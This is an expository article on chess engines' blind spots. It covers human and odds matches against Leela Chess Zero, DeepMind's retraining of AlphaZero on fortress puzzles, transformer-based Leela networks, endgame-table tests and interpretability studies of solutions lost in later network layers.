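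The clearest record of a human taking points from Leela Chess Zero on equal terms dates from 2018, when the program was new. Lichess's *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero* reports that Tang, an American grandmaster known for very fast play, scored 4 points out of 44, with one win and six draws. Leela ran on an ordinary graphics card and moved so fast that, by Lichess's estimate, a quarter of a second's thought would have prevented one of its blunders. Three of Tang's draws came by move 42 through repeated positions or an endless series of checks, neither of which requires locked pawns.

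It is still unclear whether anyone has beaten or drawn with a full-strength neural engine on equal terms since 2020, partly because few strong players try in public. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024), written for the Leela project, observes that human–engine matches have been too one-sided to interest players or spectators for more than 20 years. A lack of reported draws is therefore weaker evidence that humans cannot draw than it would be if hundreds of grandmasters had tried.

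The limited evidence suggests that human players lose heavily. According to Kaufman, a version of Komodo with a neural network, running on many processor cores, beat Nakamura 6.5–1.5 in rapid games even though it started each one two pawns down. But that result measures average strength, and a player who had practised one way of locking the board might do better than Nakamura did in ordinary games.

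Players who give advice online are more optimistic. They recommend closing the position, and some claim to have beaten engines that way. These claims are hard to assess without the moves, the engine's version and the time it had. One tip relies on the claim that the Stockfish on Lichess resigns at move 151 whatever the position. If that's true, a player could win by reaching that move, but the weakness would be in how the website runs the engine.

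### Games in which Leela starts with less material

Humans and engines now mostly meet in *odds* games, in which the stronger side starts without some of its pieces. Since late 2023, the Leela project has run programs on Lichess that give up a knight or more. *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) gives the scores of the matches with grandmasters David Navara and Awonder Liang, and Marcogio9 reports an unofficial match with Aleksandr Lenderman. Kaufman, quoted in Blass's *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), reported that Benjamin, a former US champion, led by one point with one game left, so he was sure of at least a tied match. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) cover the larger events.

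| Human side | Leela starts without | Time per player | Points, human–Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navara, March 2024 | a knight | mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 7–3 |
| Lenderman, 2024 | a knight | 15 minutes + 10 seconds | 3–15 |
| Liang, December 2024 | a knight | mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 4.5–9.5 |
| Benjamin, January 2025 | a knight | 60 minutes + 30 seconds | 4–3 after seven of eight games |
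| Nakamura, spring 2025 | a knight | a few minutes | 2–14 |
| 17 players in Jerusalem, November 2025 | a rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds | 9–22 |
| Jeffery Xiong, early 2026 | its queen, against a missing knight | 3 minutes + 1 second | 20–14 |

Leela did better against Liang than against Navara, whose rating was almost identical, largely because of new training. Navara faced one of Leela's regular networks with contempt switched on. The developers then fine-tuned a network on knight-odds games between that version and an engine that imitated strong human play. Regular self-play starts with equal material, so it rarely produces positions where one side is down a knight with everything else still on the board. The improvement fits the explanation that the weakness came from a narrow training distribution, but one match against each player is weak evidence, and Marcogio9 notes that the work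 also aimed to improve Leela's openings.

In these games, locking the position helps Leela rather than the human, because the human has the extra material. Kaufman, who runs the odds programs on his home computers, reports that in the queen-for-knight games Leela often played for closed positions in which the human could hardly make progress without giving material back. Wins against Leela took more than 70 moves on average. In an April 2025 game described by The Spectator, Leela also gave up its queen to reach a fortress against another engine, Stockfish. Stockfish rated its own position as an almost certain win, but the game ended in a draw after 132 moves.

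Xiong, whose fast-chess rating was over 2700, won a $300 prize for that 20–14 score. Organisers had offered it to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 games in a row. Several other grandmasters tried and failed, and the second-best score was Felix Xie's 25–32. Xiong credited his result to practice in even faster games against the program that gives up a queen. Participants also found it fairly easy to draw by repetition, because Leela generally allowed this while it was still far behind. In the Rybka game, by contrast, the engine was ahead and avoided the draw.

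Simplifying the position has better support than locking it. In Jerusalem, the humans won five of the 31 games at rook odds, all by trading down into a winning endgame. Trades increase the human's relative advantage in material. The human starts with 39 points to Leela's 34, but if the players trade everything except the pawns and the extra rook, the count is 13 to 8, and Leela has no pieces left to create threats with. Leela won its 18 games through complicated tactics that the humans eventually misread or ran out of time to solve.

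Simplifying still takes very accurate play. Lichess scores each player's accuracy by comparing their moves with Stockfish's, and nobody in Jerusalem won with less than 97%. Some players lost with 90–92%. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that contempt works well for the side giving odds because keeping up the tension, even by giving up another pawn or two, matters more than finding the best move. A spectator in the TalkChess forum thread *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) similarly argues that the program looks for the trickiest move and avoids trades unless it has no choice. That is only one opinion, but it fits how the Jerusalem games went.

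Other advice comes from individual players' accounts. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* describes a win over the knight-odds program and recommends an old gambit, an opening that gives up material for faster development. This approach is almost the opposite of closing the position. One player's win doesn't show how often the gambit works, whereas Xiong's result covers 34 games against an opponent that had beaten other grandmasters.

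More thinking time helps humans much more reliably than any of these plans. At rook odds, Leela had a performance rating of about 2909 in games of a few minutes against top-50 grandmasters, but 2321 in Jerusalem, where each player had 90 minutes. The two groups of opponents were very different, so the gap of almost 600 points is only a rough estimate of the effect of extra time.

These matches don't test whether Nakamura's method would still work, because Leela starts with less material and a draw is a good result for it. A fair test would use equal material, closed openings, a full-strength engine, and a large enough prize for draws that strong players would try repeatedly.

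## Retraining AlphaZero on the positions it failed

Matches against people can reveal a program's blind spot but rarely its cause. To find the cause, researchers need to change one thing about the program and see which failures disappear. Zahavy and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this with AlphaZero in the study that supplied the variations on the Penrose position above. They released the study in August 2023 and revised it in July 2024.

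Tom Zahavy returned to chess during the 2020 lockdowns and found that he was better at puzzles than at games, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI System Beats Chess Puzzles With ‘Artificial Brainstorming’* (2023). He wanted to know why computers struggled with positions that people could solve. His group guessed that AlphaZero's training had never included similar positions, a guess that is easy to test by training it on them.

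### The test positions and the two training set-ups

The experiments used the Challenge set and the Penrose set described earlier. In a Challenge puzzle where the opponent has several good replies, the program must have an answer to each of them. The 53 positions of the Penrose set fall into four groups:

| Group | Positions | Draws |
|---|---|---|
| The famous Penrose position and its variations | 17 | 15 |
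| Penrose's second position and its variations | 12 | 8 |
| Locked positions that the researchers composed | 18 | 18 |
| Fortresses from earlier studies | 6 | 5 |

A program's answer is the value it gives a position after searching. The margin of 0.25 is lenient, because any value from 0.25 to 0.75 counts as a draw. In a drawn position, even an expected score of 30% for White counts as correct. For some comparisons, the researchers also used a stricter margin of 0.1.

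The researchers had to adapt AlphaZero slightly before testing it. Its network normally receives the last few board positions as well as the current one, but a puzzle has no history. They therefore removed past positions at random during training, with a probability of 0.2, so that the network learned to play without them.

The researchers trained AlphaZero in two ways. The *full configuration* took about a week and used 4,096 positions in each of 1.6 million training steps. It kept a random tenth of the positions from each game, so its store of a million positions drew on many more games. The *fast configuration* took less than a day, used 1,024 positions per step and kept every position. It was significantly weaker at puzzles and games, but its speed let them run many experiments. All the retraining experiments used the fast configuration, with 1 million simulations for each test position.

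### Starting training games from the puzzles

In the main experiment, half of AlphaZero's training games began from the normal starting position and half from a position picked at random from the two puzzle sets. The researchers gave it no solutions, and it learned from the results as in ordinary self-play.

Half of the games started from one of 68 puzzles, so each puzzle started about 0.7% of all games. Quanta Magazine reports that the original AlphaZero played 44 million games in its first nine hours of training. With that many games, each puzzle would start more than 300,000 of them.

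The Penrose position shows how such practice can work. White sometimes pushes a pawn and loses. In other games White moves only the king, Black's bishops move around, and the fifty-move rule ends the game in a draw. That result moves the network's value for the positions in the game towards a draw. Once the network values them correctly, a later search can recognise the draw after a few moves instead of looking 100 half-moves ahead.

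The table shows the share of positions in each set that AlphaZero got right after different kinds of training. Each row marked "also" includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Where training games started | Challenge set | Penrose set |
|---|---|---|
| Normal starting position only | 11.76% | 3.64% |
| Half from the puzzles | 76.47% | 96.23% |
| Also from later positions in the Challenge puzzles | 88.23% | 96.23% |
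| Also with more random moves early in each game | 94.11% | 96.23% |
| Also with the fifty-move count already partly used up | 94.11% | 100% |

After retraining, AlphaZero judged 51 of the 53 positions in the Penrose set correctly, up from about two. The network could therefore represent the right answers, and 1 million simulations were enough once it did.

Besides recognizing the original Penrose position as a draw, the retrained program valued the king moves that hold the fortress as draws and the pawn moves as losses, both before and after searching. Plain AlphaZero also failed a Challenge puzzle in which Black is about to promote a pawn to a queen. White can save the game only by moving the king to c1, so that a bishop can lock the position after the promotion. Plain AlphaZero's policy gave every move a low probability, and its network valued all of them as wins for White. After retraining,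 it found the king move and valued the position correctly.

The Challenge percentages match 2, 13, 15 and 16 puzzles out of 17, although the set has 15. The first Penrose score, 3.64%, matches 2 positions out of 55, although that set has 53. Perhaps the sets changed size between experiments. A change in size can't explain a jump from 4% to 96%. But the results have no error margins, and one Challenge puzzle changes the score by nearly six percentage points, so the smaller gains in the table could be partly luck.

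In his interview with Quanta Magazine, Zahavy also suggested that AlphaZero failed because it was chasing "weird kinds of intrinsic rewards" it had developed in training and couldn't recognise failure. Plain AlphaZero's only reward is the result of the game, so he can only be referring loosely to habits the network had learned. The retraining results don't require this explanation, because AlphaZero improved when the researchers changed the starting positions of its games and kept the same reward.

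### Positions the program had not practised

The scores above come from positions AlphaZero had practised on, so they show only that retraining can stop particular exploits from working, which is the weakest kind of repair. Zahavy and colleagues ran two more experiments to test whether the improvement extended beyond those positions.

First, they split the Penrose set at random, trained AlphaZero on 36 positions and tested it on the other 17. It judged 15 of the 17 correctly (88.24%). With a random split, a test position usually closely resembles some in the training set, such as one with the same wall of pawns but a different number of bishops.

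The researchers then held out the famous Penrose position and its 16 variations. They trained AlphaZero on the 36 positions in the other groups, including Penrose's second position and all the locked positions, and tested it on the held-out positions. It scored 2 out of 17, or 11.76%.

The first result is weaker than it looks, because answering "draw" every time would score about 87% on the whole set and about the same on average on a random group of 17. AlphaZero's score was almost exactly that. To show that it had learned more than to answer "draw", we would need its score on the few positions that look like fortresses but are wins or losses, and the published total doesn't separate them.

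The second result is more informative because AlphaZero didn't apply even the crude rule that strange, blocked positions are usually drawn. Of the 36 positions it practised on, 31 were draws. If it had learned that rule, it would have answered "draw" throughout the held-out family and scored 15 out of 17. Whatever it learned was tied to the details of the boards it had practised on. A person would see much the same idea in the two Penrose positions, since in both the extra pieces have no way in.

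The failure on the new family of positions fits the researchers' view that AlphaZero finds such positions hard because they are unlike those it trained on. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, told Quanta Magazine that a policy learned through reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) normally doesn't generalise beyond the problem it was trained on.

The same failure also fits the explanation that AlphaZero is missing a concept and never learned to determine whether any piece can get through. The experiment can't distinguish this from a shortage of examples, because 36 positions from a few families may be too few for any network to learn a general idea. It also used only one held-out family.

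A better test would use hundreds of families and hold out several at a time. If the score on the held-out families rose steadily as the number of training families grew, the shortage of examples would be the better explanation. If it stayed near 12%, the network would probably need a different design or a hand-written rule. The test would also need more decisive positions, so that the network couldn't score well by usually answering "draw".

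Programs might help produce the positions needed for retraining. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (Feng, Veeriah and colleagues, 2025) describes puzzle generators trained with rewards based on an engine's search statistics. The researchers aimed for puzzles with unique and counter-intuitive solutions, so a generator for fortresses would need different rewards.

### Puzzles that need many good moves in a row

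At first, AlphaZero solved only 76.47% of the Challenge set, even though its training included the puzzles. Many of them need a long sequence of exact moves, and the program learns nothing about the right sequence from self-play until it happens to play it.

Suppose a solution takes five moves and AlphaZero plays each with a probability of 20%. It will then play the whole solution in about one game in 3,125. If a game starts after the first three moves, AlphaZero needs only the last two, which it will play in about one game in 25. Once the network has learned the value of that later position, a search from the start of the solution can recognise it as the goal.

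This explains why starting some games from the middle of the puzzles helped, raising the score to 88.23%. But these positions are also hints, since they lie on the correct path. Someone must already know the solution to supply them, so the method can't help with puzzles that nobody has solved.

The next change was to choose the first 15 moves of these training games at random, favoring moves that the search had visited more often. This raised the score by one puzzle to 94.11%, leaving one unsolved.

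For the last change, the researchers started some games with the fifty-move count already at 20, 40, 60 or 80 of the 100 half-moves that end the game in a draw. A search starting from a count of zero couldn't reach that draw. At 80, it is only 20 half-moves away unless someone captures or moves a pawn, so AlphaZero finds it easily. It can then learn that the same position at 60 leads to the one at 80, and so on back to zero. With this change, AlphaZero judged the last two positions in the Penrose set correctly.

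### Two scores for the same test

With 1 million simulations, plain AlphaZero scored 3.64% on the Penrose set in the study's retraining experiments but 40.88% in its comparison with other engines. Zahavy and colleagues do not discuss the difference.

The difference between the scores most likely comes from the training, since the retraining experiments used the fast configuration and the comparison with other engines used the full one. But a score 11 times higher is a large effect for training alone, and the lower score implies a total of 55 positions, so the test itself may also have differed.

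If the longer training accounts for the gap, ordinary self-play improved AlphaZero's judgement of these positions from about 2 correct answers to about 22 without showing it any of them. The jump from 3.64% to 96.23% would then overstate how much a fully trained AlphaZero would gain from practising on the puzzles, since it would start at about 41%. The retraining experiments also don't show whether a fully trained network would apply what it learned to a new family of puzzles better than the fast network did.

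### How much more thinking time helps

To see what search can do by itself, the researchers gave each program two amounts of thinking time without retraining its network. Stockfish and Crystal had 2 or 20 minutes per move. AlphaZero, fully trained this time, had 1 million or 100 million simulations, which the researchers treated as equivalent to those times.

Crystal, the modified Stockfish, has hand-written code for positions such as fortresses. For contrast, the table includes the Hard Talkchess set, 200 puzzles that computer-chess enthusiasts collected because they were difficult for engines.

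| Program | Penrose set, short | Penrose set, long | Hard Talkchess, short | Hard Talkchess, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | 30.44% | 32.23% | 56.71% | 73.93% |
| Stockfish 15 | 42.30% | 56.60% | 79.62% | 87.56% |
| Crystal | 54.48% | 58.49% | 81.51% | 87.56% |
| AlphaZero | 40.88% | 45.28% | 32.38% | 66.03% |

With 100 times as many simulations, AlphaZero doubled its score on the Hard Talkchess puzzles but judged only about two more positions in the Penrose set correctly. Its score on the Challenge set rose only from 28.89% to 30.00%. Limited search therefore explains many of AlphaZero's failures on hard puzzles, but few of its failures on fortresses and locked positions.

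AlphaZero's search averages the network's estimates of the positions it reaches, which can explain why searching longer helps in tactical puzzles but not in fortresses. In a tactical puzzle, a longer search reaches positions where the outcome is obvious, such as a checkmate or a lost queen, and the average becomes more accurate. In a fortress, nearly all the positions it reaches look alike. If the network wrongly estimates all of them as lost for White, an average of 100 million estimates is as wrong as an average of 1 million.

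Stockfish 15 gained more from extra time. It might have gained more still with a larger memory, because a search in a locked position reaches the same positions repeatedly. The engines had only 1 gigabyte for storing positions they had already examined, which is small for a 20-minute search on 16 processor threads.

Crystal's handwritten code helped it about as much as ten times more thinking time helped Stockfish 15. Crystal judged about 29 positions correctly after 2 minutes, and Stockfish 15 judged 30 correctly after 20 minutes. With 20 minutes each, Crystal judged one more position correctly than Stockfish 15 but still got 22 wrong. The code seems to do little harm on ordinary puzzles. Of 560 puzzles from Lichess games, Crystal solved 98.38% in the short test and Stockfish 15 solved 98.98%. But games between engines, which Stockfish's developers rely on, would be a stricter test.

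### A team of ten players

Training a program on the positions it fails requires knowing those positions in advance. Zahavy and colleagues wanted a remedy for positions that nobody had thought of, so they trained a team of different players, none of them on the puzzles, in the hope that one would handle positions that the others could not. Steingrimsson had suggested something similar for fortresses in 2021.

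All ten players share one network. An additional input tells the network which player it is, so the same position can produce ten different policies and values. Nine players receive a reward for playing differently from the others, while player 0 only tries to win. The reward depends on where each player's pieces usually stand:

r = (1 − (d/ℓ)³) · φ·(ψᵢ − ψⱼ)

Here φ describes where the pieces stand in the position just reached, ψᵢ is the average of these descriptions over player i's games, and ψⱼ is the same average for the player most similar to i. The distance between the two averages is d, and ℓ is the target distance. The second part of the formula is high when the position is more typical of player i than of player j. The first part controls how strongly this counts. It is 0.875 when the players are half the target distance apart, zero when they reach it, and negative beyond it. Negative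 values pull the players back together, so they don't play worse in order to be different.

The players developed different habits. Player 5, for example, often placed its kingside bishop on g2, behind a pawn on g3, while player 3 castled later than most. In 3,233 opening positions, the team chose an average of 2.45 different moves per position with 400 simulations, the number it used in training. With 100,000 simulations the average fell to 1.65, so a longer search made the players more alike.

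To solve a puzzle, each of the ten players searches separately, and the program then chooses one of them. The rule that worked best in games takes the players whose value estimates are close to the highest and picks the one with the lowest estimate, because the highest of ten uncertain estimates is usually too high. The researchers also counted how often at least one of the ten was right. This score is an upper limit on how often any selection rule could be right, since picking the right player every time would require knowing the answer.

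The team scored 57.18% of the points against plain AlphaZero, a gain of about 50 Elo. Player 0 alone gained about 30, even though the whole team had played no more training games than plain AlphaZero. The rest came from using different players for different openings. The researchers chose the player for each opening based on results in other games with that opening against the same opponent, so the gain might be smaller against an unfamiliar one. The gain also measures average strength, which can rise while a blind spot remains.

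The results on the puzzles were more mixed:

| | Penrose set, 1 million simulations | Penrose set, 100 million | Challenge set, 1 million | Challenge set, 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain AlphaZero | 40.88% | 45.28% | 28.89% | 30.00% |
| Player 0 | 40.88% | 50.31% | 15.56% | 42.22% |
| Chosen player | 41.51% | 49.69% | 17.78% | 42.22% |
| Best of all ten | 43.40% | 54.72% | 40.00% | 53.33% |

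On the Penrose set with the longer search, the chosen player judged about two more positions correctly than plain AlphaZero. The best-of-all score was only five positions higher, one behind Stockfish 15 and two behind Crystal. On the Challenge set, the team did worse than plain AlphaZero with the short search and better with the long one. Only the best-of-all score was roughly double AlphaZero's on this set, although the researchers say that the team doubled it. The chosen player gained 12 points, or about two puzzles.

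The best-of-all score also shows how much the players' mistakes overlapped. If each of the ten had judged half of the Penrose set correctly and their mistakes had been independent, at least one would have been right on about 99.9% of the positions. Instead, all ten were wrong on 24 of the 53. Their shared network probably contributed, since a gap in what the network has learned affects every player that uses it.

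There is also reason to expect a varied team to miss positions like Penrose's. Zahavy and colleagues point out that even a perfect player would have little experience of positions that good play doesn't reach. Different good players reach different positions, so variety widens the team's experience. But Black has three dark-squared bishops in the Penrose position, so at least two must be promoted pawns, and a player trying to win almost always promotes to a queen. A team can therefore add many new styles of good play without ever reaching that position.

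The team also takes a lot of computing to run, because its ten players need ten searches. Plain AlphaZero couldn't use as much computing in a single search, because more than 100 million simulations exceeded the available memory. On the Lichess puzzles, the researchers made the comparison fairer by letting player 0 search several times with different random choices. The team still solved more puzzles, so its variety helped beyond the extra attempts.

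Outside researchers differed mainly in emphasis. Antoine Cully of Imperial College London, who has used varied strategies to help a damaged robot keep walking, told Quanta Magazine that searching for different solutions helps find ones a single approach would miss. Allison Liemhetcharat, a computer scientist at DoorDash, thought a team was more likely to include a player that had trained on something relevant, but doubted that this would fully solve generalisation. The Penrose-set results support her more cautious view.

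## What later Leela Chess Zero networks learned and still miss

Zahavy and colleagues changed the positions that AlphaZero practised on, whereas the Leela Chess Zero project changed the network's design. By 2024 its strongest networks were *transformers*, the design behind large language models such as GPT-4, instead of the *convolutional* networks that AlphaZero used. With the new design, Leela has held fortresses in games that Stockfish scored as won, but it still misses some checkmates in two moves when it plays without search.

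### From neighbouring squares to the whole board

Both kinds of network process the board in layers. A convolutional layer updates its description of each square using only that square and its immediate neighbours, so information moves one square per layer and takes seven layers to get from one corner of the board to the opposite one. AlphaZero's network was deep enough for this, but the information had to pass through the squares in between, even if it was irrelevant to them. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, argue that the convolutional design suits Go, where it came from, better than chess, where a bishop or queen can act across the whole board.

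A transformer compares every square with every other square in each layer. For a square i, it gives each square j a score:

e(i,j) = (q(i) + a(i,j)) · (k(j) + b(i,j)) / √d

Here q(i) and k(j) are lists of d numbers that the network computes from its current descriptions of the two squares. The lists a(i,j) and b(i,j) are specific to that pair of squares and stay the same in every chess position. The layer turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and updates square i with the weighted average of the contributions from all the squares. The terms a and b let the network learn, for example, that a1 and h8 lie on the same diagonal. In a comparison of small networks, this version predicted the move recorded as best in training 59.3% of the time, against 57.4% for a version given only each square's own location.

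Each layer makes this calculation many times in parallel, and each copy is called a *head*. Monroe and Chalmers' largest network has 243 million parameters and 15 layers of 32 heads. Most of its heads each follow the movement of one type of piece. One head gives weight to all squares of the same colour as square i, and another to the pieces that can move to square i.

This could matter for fortresses because a fortress fails if a single entry square is open. The network has to combine information about every square along a wall that may cross the whole board, and about the pieces that could reach that wall. A head that groups squares by colour also has direct access to the square colours that decide the Penrose position. But the heads alone show only that this information is readily available, not whether the network uses it to recognise a fortress.

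In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) later replaced the fixed terms with ones that the network computes from the position on the board. They did this partly because distant squares affect each other less in closed positions, where the pawns are locked. However, they did not measure the effect of the change in those positions. Their example is an attention head that follows many kinds of movement early in the game and mostly king moves late in it.

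Transformer networks have clearly made Leela stronger on average. Monroe and colleagues played a version with a 191-million-parameter transformer against one with a convolutional network of about the same size, in 2,000 games at each of three speeds. The transformer version scored about 66% at the fastest speed, and its advantage was more than 100 Elo at all three. Leela with transformers also finished ahead of Stockfish in three online tournaments, including a knockout cup in which it beat Stockfish in the final. In early experiments, transformers trained on the games of convolutional networks became as strong as those trained on the games of other transformers. That suggests much of the improvement came from the network design itself and did not require a new kind of training game.

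### Two fortresses against Stockfish

In game 189 of a rapid event in the 23rd Computer Chess Championship, Leela was losing to Stockfish and set up a fortress. It was using a 190-million-parameter transformer that Monroe and Chalmers had trained. They later gave one position from the game to their largest network, without search. Its policy gave the only drawing move, king to g7, a probability of 92.8%. It estimated a 2.2% chance of a win, 76.3% of a draw and 21.5% of a loss.

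That is an expected score of about 0.40, which counts as a draw by the Penrose set's standard and also just meets the stricter margin of 0.1. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and put itself seven pawns ahead. For over 100 moves its score stayed above +3, which normally means a win more than 99% of the time. The fifty-move rule doesn't allow that many moves without a capture or a pawn move, so Stockfish presumably kept making them to postpone the draw.

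The April 2025 game in which Leela gave up its queen was similar. Before the sacrifice, Stockfish had a rook for a bishop and a pawn, was attacking Leela's king, and was about to win another pawn. Luke McShane writes in The Spectator that a person can easily see that Stockfish's queen and rooks had no way in, but Stockfish could not. Stockfish moved its rooks and queen around for more than 30 moves. On move 83 it began giving up rook material on e5 to break the position open, which McShane calls the only try, but Leela's pieces still covered every square where the queen could enter.

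Monroe and Chalmers' other example from a game is better evidence that the network recognises a general idea, because they changed the position to test it. In a game from the 21st championship, Leela, playing Black, pushed a pawn to b4 and shut in White's rook on b3. The large network also prefers this move, with a probability of 37%, and estimates Black's chances as 40.3% to win and 54.1% to draw. Removing White's pawn on b2 lets the rook out. Although Black is then a pawn better off, the network's estimate of a Black win falls to 17.1% and the probability of b4 to 4.76%. A program that mainly counted material would have raised its estimate of a Black win. In the real game, Stockfish didn't evaluate its position as worse until several moves later, after searching hundreds of millions of positions.

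These examples were all hand-picked. Monroe and Chalmers chose positions to show their network's style of play, and McShane chose an unusually attractive game from a match that Stockfish won. They did not count the fortresses that Leela failed to recognise or the winning positions that it mistook for fortresses. The examples also seem to conflict with the players' reports from 2025, mentioned earlier, that Leela judged a simple locked position no better than Stockfish did. Both could be true if Leela recognises the kinds of fortress that arise in games between strong engines but fails on artificial ones.

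*Chessformer* doesn't settle this, because it measures playing strength, accuracy on ordinary puzzles and prediction of human moves. Zahavy and colleagues compared Stockfish, Crystal and AlphaZero, but not Leela. A useful next test would give a current Leela transformer the Penrose set and an equal number of similar-looking positions that one side can win. The test should set the fifty-move count to zero, because Leela's networks receive it as an input and a high count could lead a network to predict a draw even if it would otherwise misjudge the position.

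### Endgames with a known answer

Endgames with very few pieces allow a more systematic test, though of an older kind of network. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, compared Leela's moves with *endgame tables*, which list the result of every position under perfect play. They tested two snapshots from one training run on all nontrivial endgames with three or four pieces. The weaker network was rated 1717 after 60 updates from random play, and the stronger one was rated 3062. A move counted as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

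The table shows the stronger network's mistakes with four pieces on the board.

| Endgame | Positions | Mistakes by the network alone | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 |
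| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 |

Overall, the stronger network made a mistake in about one position in 430 without search and about one in 29,000 with 400 simulations. Training also helped a lot. The weaker network made mistakes in 10% of these positions without search and 0.8% with it, so even with search it made more than three times as many mistakes as the stronger network made without search.

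The search did best when the network valued positions accurately. In one example, the policy gave a slightly higher probability to a queen move that only draws (10.7%) than to the winning one (9.7%). The network valued the position after the winning move at 0.35 and the position after the drawing move at 0.01, so the search switched to the winning move after a few simulations. In another position, two king moves win and a third only draws. Both the network's policy and its value favored the drawing move, and the search needed about 12,000 simulations to overcome this.

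Searching can also make Leela's choice of move worse. In one position the policy narrowly favoured the winning pawn move, but the network gave a higher value to the position after a drawing king move. With up to 1,600 simulations, Leela played the king move. It returned to the pawn move at about 2,700 simulations, once the search was deep enough to confirm the win.

In all the examples that Haque and colleagues studied, a longer search eventually found the right move. Longer searches also helped AlphaZero on tactical puzzles but hardly helped on fortresses.

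The drawn positions also suggest a problem with rare cases. Only 3.4% of queen against rook positions are draws, and the stronger network alone made errors in about 2% of them, several times its error rate in the whole endgame. It also made more errors at distances from checkmate that are rare in the tables. This fits the explanation that the training distribution was too narrow, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers counted positions in the tables, not in Leela's training games.

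*Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, by Haque, Husna and colleagues, extended the test to king, queen and rook against king and queen, using a random 1% of more than 200 million positions. Draws were again much harder for Leela than wins, and more search helped a lot. In practice, engines can avoid such errors by looking up positions in the tables. The tests matter because they measure mistakes across whole classes of positions, which the fortress examples don't.

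### Plaskett's puzzle

Leela's search can fail completely on a long forced checkmate. In 1987 the English grandmaster James Plaskett showed the players at a Brussels tournament a puzzle by the Dutch composer Gijs van Breukelen. Only Mikhail Tal, a former world champion, solved it. In the intended solution, White sacrifices a knight and then a newly promoted queen before checkmating with a bishop. Black defends by promoting two pawns to knights instead of queens. The original puzzle has a mistake that lets Black escape, so researchers use a corrected version with one knight on a different square.

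In *Chess AI*, Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2022) tested Stockfish 14 and a Leela network from before the change to transformers on the puzzle. Stockfish at first rated Black's position as better and did not have the winning move among its top five. It found the move at a reported depth of about 40 half-moves, although the checkmate is only 29 half-moves away. The reported depth is a rough average, because Stockfish searches unpromising moves less deeply. White's third move gives up a knight, so Stockfish probably ranked it low and searched it less deeply.

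Leela did not find the checkmate after searching 60 million positions. Of those, 92.4% followed a knight capture and only 0.36%, about 216,000, followed the winning knight check. The policy gave the capture 15.75% and the check 7.40%. If the search had valued both moves equally, the bonus in its formula would have given the check nearly half as many visits as the capture. The check got about one visit for every 257 the capture got, so the policy explains only a small part of the gap.

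Most of it came from how Leela judged the positions that followed. Its main line after the winning check began correctly, but on the third move it promoted a pawn instead of sacrificing the knight with a bishop check, and reached a position that is lost for White. Leela also has an output that predicts how long the game will last. Once all moves looked lost, this output steered the search towards the capture, which would prolong the game most.

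The experiment used one puzzle, and newer networks might do better, but it shows that the two engines can have opposite weaknesses. Stockfish is good at finding a forced win among many odd-looking moves but can misjudge a static position. Leela can recognise some of those positions but may barely examine a sacrifice whose reward comes many moves later.

### Solutions that disappear inside the network

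A network that plays the wrong move may never have found the right one, or it may have found it in an early layer and replaced it in later layers. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, looked for the second kind of failure in a 15-layer Leela transformer.

Researchers used a technique called the *logit lens* to see which move the network would play if its calculation stopped after a given layer. They switched off the contributions of all later layers and passed the result to the part of the network that produces the policy. In their tournament, the network was rated about 600 when stopped after the first layer, 1670 when stopped after the second-to-last, and 2268 when run in full. Later layers improve play a great deal on average, but in some puzzles, which the researchers call *forgotten puzzles*, the solution appears at an earlier layer but not in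 the final output.

The sample contains 8,648 forgotten puzzles. The filter kept only puzzles with a single best line that is hard to find without looking ahead. It also required the network to give each later move of the solution a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. The same filter gave 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. Of the forgotten puzzles, 45.6% end in checkmate, and about half of those are checkmates in two moves.

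In 87.3% of the puzzles with forgotten solutions, the solver has to give up material, and more than three-quarters of the correct moves are checks. In 68.3% of cases the network plays a quiet move instead. A layer that gave high probability to checks and captures in general would find many of these solutions by chance, so the logit lens alone doesn't prove that the network had solved the puzzles.

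To test this, the researchers repeated experiments by Jenner and colleagues, who had found in 2024 that this Leela network represents future moves internally. In one attention head, they cut the single connection that carries information from the square where the solver's second move lands to the square where the first move lands. Each head has 4,096 such connections, one for each pair of squares. In 61.6% of the forgotten puzzles, cutting this connection affected the correct move more than cutting the other 4,095 together. In one checkmate-in-two puzzle, it reduced the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%. A simple program could also predict the solver's second move from the network's internal numbers in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones. The network was therefore looking ahead in many of the forgotten puzzles, and the correct line still influenced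 its output.

### Steering the network away from safety

The researchers suspected that a learned preference for safe moves was replacing the solutions. They measured it with terms from an old handwritten Stockfish evaluation, such as the safety of one's own king. For a term c, the preference of a layer is the average change in c over the moves m that it might play:

Δc = Σ π(m) · (c after m − c before m)

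where π(m) is the probability that the layer gives to m. Suppose a layer gives 70% to a quiet move that improves king safety by 20 points and 30% to a sacrifice that worsens it by 40. Its preference is then 14 − 12, or +2. In Leela, the early and middle layers leaned towards attack, and the late layers increasingly favoured safety.

Sandmann and colleagues then changed the network's internal values while it was running. Using ordinary positions and no puzzles, they found the direction of change that would make the output depend more on the opponent's threats, and shifted the second-to-last layer the opposite way. This recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, as the network solved 519 new puzzles and lost 129. Shifts in random directions had much less effect.

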